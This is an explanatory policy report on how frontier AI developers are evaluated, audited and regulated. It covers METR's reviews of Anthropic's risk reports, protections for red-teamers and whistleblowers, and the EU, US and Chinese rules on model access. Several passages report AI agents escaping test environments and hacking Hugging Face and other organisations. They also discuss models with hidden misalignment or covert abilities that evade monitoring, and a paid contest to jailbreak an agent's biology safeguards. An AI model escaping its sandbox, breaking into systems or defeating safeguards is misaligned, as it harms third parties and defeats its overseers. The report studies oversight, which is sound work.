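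*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October review. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on the draft, but kept all its conclusions.

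The redacted public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low partly because models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other misalignment. It lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but because of the models' limited abilities much more than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so its main reason for agreeing could disappear with a more capable model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

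The internal report contained examples, missing from the public version, that led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could tell readers this but could not show them the examples. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. But leaving them out also made Anthropic look better, and only someone who has read both versions can judge whether it was justified.

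By the time this review appeared, Anthropic had changed the terms for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions.

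On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the results of a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Internal risk report | Private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Could Anthropic veto it? | Yes | No, under the new terms |
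| What could Anthropic redact? | Any part | Any non-public information |
| What did it redact? | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely give its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any findings depended heavily on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

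METR's second document released that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The finding is serious because such a threshold is supposed to prompt precautions before the risk becomes high. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning for themselves.

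METR knew far more in November than in October, but its readers could check less of its work. This is partly unavoidable, since an evaluator with deeper access sees more secrets. A ban on vetoes also does not guarantee an informative report. Anthropic had no veto in November, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It had cut nothing from METR's October review, which it could have vetoed.

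Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that an evaluator's verdict is worth much less without the evidence, because scientists have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might escape human control. Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy what works, let outside scientists reach their own conclusions, and make it easier to tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones.

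Cotra accepts that some redactions are inevitable. In August METR investigated an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as METR could. The November assessment did not give readers enough information to do that.

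### Keeping evaluators from becoming a weak point

Developers also worry that evaluators will leak or lose what they are shown. Hurel and colleagues studied this risk for RUSI by holding three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulting individual experts. The 39 experts they heard from included staff of frontier developers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and government officials. The study covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators. Google, which decides how much access outsiders get to its own models, supported the project.

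The study identifies seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its outputs
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- theft of login credentials
- access that continues after the work has finished

Hurel and colleagues rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, ranging from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. They propose technical, procedural and contractual controls and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Their principles include giving evaluators only the access they need, and only for a limited time.

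Credential theft is a real danger. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target than one with a key to public models.

The severity ratings are indicative judgements by experts, and few recorded incidents exist to test them against. They are still useful in a negotiation, because a developer that refuses access for security reasons can point to a particular risk, and the evaluator can respond with the control the study recommends for it.

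Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues found no agreed meaning of sufficient access, and their study does not settle how much is enough. Some companies give outsiders almost no access to their unreleased models. The study proposes common names for levels of access, shared security standards and regular updates as threats change. Common names would at least let readers of two test reports see whether the evaluators had comparable access.

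### Testing without an agreement

Most researchers have no testing agreement and use the same products as everyone else, under the same terms. To test a safeguard, they have to try to defeat it. A developer's filters may be unable to distinguish this from a real attack, and the attempt may breach the usage policy. The developer can then close the account, which ends the research.

Researchers also face some legal risk. Besides the hacking statute, another American law forbids circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. It is uncertain whether either law covers jailbreaking a chatbot, and that uncertainty may deter researchers such as graduate students from trying it.

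*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. For example, universities or other independent bodies could approve projects in advance, and researchers could have a fair appeal if the developer closed their accounts by mistake. Researchers need both protections because a promise not to sue does little to help someone who has lost access.

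Advance approval by an independent body would remove much of the risk, which developers may raise as an objection, that criminals would pose as researchers to keep their accounts. An impostor would have to submit a convincing project under a real name. Independent approval would also prevent a developer from protecting only the researchers it expects to be kind to it. However, it would require money and staff, and a researcher who spots a problem by chance may not have registered a project.

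US authorities have given researchers partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main hacking statute. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research into bias or misinformation. In 2024 copyright officials declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on circumvention, partly because they thought companies' control of accounts was the real obstacle. If they were right, a change to copyright law would help researchers less than a technical safe harbour would.

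Developers sometimes offer rewards for defeating their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that could get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions about biology. Participants were allowed to attack the safeguards but had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy is reasonable for a working method of extracting dangerous information. But if participants cannot even report that they succeeded, the public learns nothing from the program about how well the safeguards work.

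### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that made outside auditing a public commitment. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would introduce "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess them. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

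The auditors would also assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies said they would try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed such incidents.

Trump posted the accord on social media, so the public can read it, unlike the federal framework for early access. The accord is voluntary, though Trump described it as "morally binding." According to its text, legislation might eventually make sense. Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to.

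The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. They have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, form an internal monitoring team and announce a process for introducing controls, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

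Companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due, although an auditor normally compares a company's conduct with a standard. Cotra had warned that developers' safety claims were too imprecise to verify cleanly, and that the field needed investigations to produce evidence before it could have meaningful audits. An auditor who starts in January may therefore have to help write the standard, and would then find it harder to criticise later.

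### Who chooses, who reads and what follows

Under the reported terms, each company chooses its own auditor. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also hire and pay their financial auditors, but federal law sets rules on auditor independence, investors can read the audit opinion, and a regulator inspects the auditors' work. The published accounts of the accord include no equivalent safeguards.

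Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a difficult case because it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, and therefore earns money when its clients trust the model. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to avoid alarming those clients. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Several evaluators with different interests should be more credible than one, provided they can all see the important evidence.

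Critics also doubt the independence of METR, although it does not sell Claude. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties.

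METR's published criticism is good evidence that these ties have not made it deferential. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October, but this does not address Gyges's point about authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and one of them said the company had objected to how they communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns.

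Under the accord, the main reader of an audit is a committee of the company's board. Directors, unlike the public, can read an unredacted report and question the chief executive about it. But their legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders, while a dangerous model could also harm people with no stake in the company. The reported terms do not require companies to publish audits or show them to the government. Since METR will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, the public may learn a good deal about Anthropic and nothing about another signatory. Trump has suggested a board of about ten people to oversee the effort. If that board could read the audits, at least someone outside the companies could compare them.

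The accord sets no penalty for an unfavorable report. A company could fix the problem and delay a model, or it could dispute the finding and hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

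Companies also have reason to fear that the government will overreact. In June, officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon on flaws in Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic then lost its two newest models for 18 days. A developer may therefore prefer a lenient auditor, or an audit shared only with its board, even if it wants to know what is wrong with its models.

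## Employee confidentiality agreements and whistleblower protection

If a developer quietly gives a restricted model to a company that failed its vetting, the first people to notice will probably be employees, such as the account manager who sets up the login or the engineer who turns off the filters. Outside auditors mostly see what the developer chooses to show them, and customers see only their own accounts. The company that got access has no reason to complain, and rejected applicants do not know that someone else got an exception.

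Employees may also know about a weakness long before it causes harm. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI did not mention these warnings in August, when it replied to an earlier letter from one of them.

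### What employees agree to

New employees at technology companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement that still binds them after they leave. It covers information such as model designs, unpublished test results and the names of customers. A former employee can still call the company reckless, but may be unable to disclose the evidence.

A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, even criticism that is true and based entirely on public information. Someone bound by one might not be free to call a published safety policy weak. Companies often ask departing employees to agree to one in exchange for severance pay.

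Equity conditions can make either promise much more costly to break. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. If the company can cancel vested units, it can punish a former employee without suing. It may also be able to make the units hard to sell, since employees of a private company can often sell only when the company organises a sale.

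Internal information rules set out which employees may talk to outsiders, what approval they need and which messaging apps they may use. The employer can usually change these rules without asking employees to sign again, and the usual penalty for breaking them is dismissal. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, unless the real reason is one the law forbids. Retaliation for whistleblowing can be a forbidden reason, but only if a statute covers what the employee disclosed and to whom.

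### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from revealing its existence. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

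Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Altman was responsible for what he signed, even if he had not read every clause.

Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing non-disparagement promises unless the promise was mutual. Even if OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units, as Altman said, former employees had good reason to take the threat seriously, because they could not know that the company would hold back, and a test case might have cost them millions of dollars.

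The reversal left confidentiality duties in place. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) reported that 11 of them came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and pointed out that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Their remaining confidentiality duties may partly explain this, since employees who are allowed to criticise a company still need permission to publish its documents.

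Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half the signatories were anonymous. They wanted companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Such a commitment would protect an employee whose managers had ignored a serious warning. But it would let each employee judge when the internal process had failed, and one who judged wrongly could reveal a valuable secret to a competitor. The signatories accepted that people should not release more confidential information than necessary.

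In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any right to a whistleblower reward. The commission's rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

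In another dispute from that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said OpenAI's human resources department had warned him for sending the board a memo about the danger of foreign espionage (thezvi, *OpenAI #8*, 2024). OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive, and that this was normal practice. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

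### Three dismissals in 2026

A similar disagreement followed the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's separate investigation. Wang managed safety programmes, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

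OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the decision to fire them was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*). In a memo to staff, a research leader praised the researchers' contributions to safety and denied that the company had retaliated against them.

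The researchers describe different circumstances behind their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company objected to her accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni was negotiating with other companies about how to keep advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

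*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026) is a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees. In it, they deny giving The Information a story about less monitorable model designs, and say the story undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three had also heard rumours about a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

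Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

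Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy. But they make it harder for an employer to check what somebody shared, and for an innocent employee to prove they shared nothing secret. OpenAI also had recent cause to worry about espionage. The Free Press Journal reported that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. None of the accounts connects the three researchers with that case.

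The two sides' claims about METR do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI could have wanted Korbak to work with METR and still objected to something he sent or how he sent it, so it matters exactly what the rules were. Korbak and colleagues write that, during the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's policies "were being developed in real time". If so, an employee could have followed the accepted practice in August and still have broken a rule as the company understood it in September.

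Korbak and colleagues also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. This is plausible, particularly because staff have not learned what the three did wrong, but they offer no count of those affected or testimony from people still at the company. All three had publicly called for slower development or raised safety concerns in September. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, so support for pacing cannot by itself explain why the company dismissed these three.

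OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or policies involved, and it did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three researchers had broken. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule, whether anyone was harmed, or whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to describe a leak in public, but it could let an independent reviewer compare the messages with the rules in force when the researchers sent them. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

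### Which disclosures the law protects

American law gives employees no general right to reveal a company's secrets to the public. A 2016 federal statute protects someone from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The statute does not directly bar the employer from firing them for doing so.

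California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, provides more specific protection. Developers may not use a contract or policy to prevent certain employees from reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They also may not punish those employees for reporting. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

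SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

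The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. This protection has applied since August 2026 and covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. No contract can waive it. People can report internally or to a public authority, and the Commission's AI Office has an online reporting tool. They can go public if an authority fails to act in time, or immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

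A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill. Both will lapse if they are not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### An unapproved customer

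If an employee in San Francisco learned that their company had given a restricted model to a customer that failed its vetting, the three sets of rules would treat the employee's report differently.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
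| Who can receive the report | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
| What it must concern | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security lapse or a serious danger to the public |

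SB 53 would probably protect the employee if they were a safety researcher, but probably not if they were an account manager. The sale would also have to break the act or create a catastrophic danger. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, so the sale could break the act if the developer's framework promised to limit the model to vetted users. A promise made only on a help page or in a private contract would probably not be enough. In that case, the employee would need reason to believe that this customer's access created a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage.

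The account manager might have a better chance under California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of a statute or regulation to the government or to a manager. The law would help if the customer was under US sanctions, for instance, because the sale could then be illegal, but not if the customer was a lawful American business and the developer had broken only its own admission rules.

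The EU whistleblower directive would cover the report if the employee reasonably believed that the sale breached the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks and keep those models secure, so bypassing a vetting procedure used for this purpose could be a breach. An employee in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but might have no European remedy if dismissed, because the protection against retaliation works through the employment laws of EU countries. The directive also leaves countries free to protect classified information, which could matter if the customer was a defence ministry.

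The federal bill would fit this case best. Its definition of a security vulnerability includes lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means". The employee could argue that this covers a customer who gained access through an unauthorised exception, but the company might reply that a customer who only sends prompts to a model has not acquired it.

Neither SB 53 nor the bill includes journalists or private evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. An employee who told METR about the sale would therefore have less legal protection than one who told the attorney general, even if METR was better able to judge the danger. For the same reason, it is doubtful that SB 53 would cover Korbak's communications with METR. The House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers describe their contacts with outsiders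 as part of their normal work. The researchers have asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect staff in many situations that whistleblower laws do not cover.

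## How statutes govern access, and how they compare with contracts

Whistleblower laws depend largely on other statutes to define what is illegal, and few AI statutes specify who may use a model. Most AI statutes require developers to assess risks, publish documents and answer a regulator's questions, but leave the choice of customers to contracts. Export controls go further in restricting access, and older laws on dangerous materials require the government to approve individual users.

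### What the EU AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires the developer to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The developer must also give businesses that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits. This information must include the model's licence and acceptable use policies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Annex XII*, but the article doesn't regulate what those terms allow or forbid.

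The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these developers to test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect both the models and the computers they run on.

Developers can reduce some risks by restricting access. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives staged access, such as opening a model only to vetted users at first, as an example of a safeguard. A programme like Anthropic's for Mythos can therefore help a developer meet its duty to reduce risks under the EU's AI Act, although the Act doesn't say whom the programme must admit.

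### What the Commission can demand

Unlike METR and other private evaluators, the European Commission does not need a developer's agreement to inspect a model. *Article 91* lets it request the documents and information it needs to check compliance. If these are insufficient, or if there may be a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate the model directly. According to RUSI's commentary, developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, which is a good reason to make the power compulsory.

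The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows this access to include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. A developer could otherwise use those logs to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

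The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared staff or resources and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture, which has a business group with Anthropic, would probably struggle to qualify.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

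That last power resembles the one US officials used against Anthropic in June, but European law gives the developer more ways to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full, unredacted file if they promise not to share it, even with their client. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards are weaker for an urgent ban. The developer could challenge the ban in court, but the model would normally stay off the market in the meantime.

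The rights to be heard belong to the developer, and a hospital that relied on the model would have no comparable right. For customers, a lawful withdrawal in Europe could therefore feel much like the American one.

### Escaped agents and the research exemption

The Commission's first big test concerns incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

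On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One exemption protects models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (current wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly, since both develop models to sell. A broader exemption is a greater obstacle for the Commission because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests.

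The Commission has several possible answers. The broader exemption ends when a developer releases the model, so it should not protect tests of a version already on sale. Developers also have a duty to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and attacking real companies was not the agents' intended purpose.

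Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, has argued that the Act can apply as soon as a developer uses a system internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a narrower description, under which the duties can cover models used in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A coding agent that helps OpenAI's engineers maintain ChatGPT might meet this description, but a model that has only been used in a test environment probably would not.

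This dispute matters for access because usually only the developer's staff can use the newest models for the first weeks or months. If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think, the Commission could fine a developer for poorly documenting a model on sale, but perhaps not for letting an unreleased model hack a company.

### What regulators must keep secret

The public may learn little even if the European Commission investigates thoroughly. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The independent experts on the Commission's *AI scientific panel*, who met on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, have each signed a confidentiality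 declaration.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 looks balanced but in practice creates an imbalance and leads to failures of disclosure. The post recommended giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The July regulation moves in that direction by specifying in detail what a developer must open to inspection and who may read the file.

Statutory secrecy can be as strict as a non-disclosure agreement, but anyone can read the rule that imposes it. The officials who see the evidence can also order changes to the model, whereas METR could only publish its criticism of Anthropic.

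### Published promises in California and New York

California's SB 53 relies mainly on developers' own promises. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and use outside evaluators, which makes a vague framework easier to comply with than a precise one.

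With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report on its intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. This requirement covers an ordinary usage policy but probably not a special limit or permission in one customer's contract. A confidential testing agreement doesn't trigger the report, because the law doesn't count giving someone a model mainly for evaluation as a release.

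Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand, but the retention requirement discourages abuse because the state attorney general could later obtain the original in a lawsuit and compare it with the published version.

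SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, which the EU's exemption may leave unregulated. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of submission are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the attorney general can sue over breaches, for up to $1 million each. That is a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size, so the embarrassment of a public case may deter it more than the penalty.

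New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have come much closer to controlling access than anything in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and their amendments dropped the ban. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and may make redactions on much the same grounds as in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

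Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute, so overriding either law would still take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Export controls and rented chips

American export law comes closer to controlling who can use a technology. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods and technologies need a licence, and for which countries and recipients. The exporter applies, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. If Commerce intends to refuse, it must normally tell the exporter why and allow 20 days for a response. An exporter who is refused a licence can appeal within the department.

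The statute also generally bars the public release of information from licence applications. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, although a company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their powers or breached the Constitution.

The Commerce Department has never settled how this export-control system applies to AI models. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but four months later the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic went beyond weights to cover ordinary use of a model over the internet, on doubtful legal grounds.

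A newer rule regulates remote computing by controlling the hardware. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Commerce Department has long controlled the chips, so the rule does not depend on treating each remote session as an export.

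The rule controls the means of training and running models, not who may send a prompt to Claude or ChatGPT. It also depends on contracts. The owner of a data centre needs to know who is renting its chips, and will probably have to make customers disclose who owns them and promise not to resell capacity. A false answer from a customer in Singapore would then breach the contract and create a problem for the data centre's licence.

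### China's filing rules

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

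For an assessment under the national technical standard, the provider assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering risks that range from discrimination to content that undermines state power. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Officials also run their own tests. Providers generally wait for the regulator to accept a filing before they launch, so the filing procedure works much like a licence.

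The regulator publishes a list of the services it has accepted, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. Outsiders can therefore check whether a service has been through the process. They can't do this for a model reviewed under the US federal framework. They learn much less about why the regulator refuses a service. A company that builds an app on an accepted model can usually go through a simpler registration.

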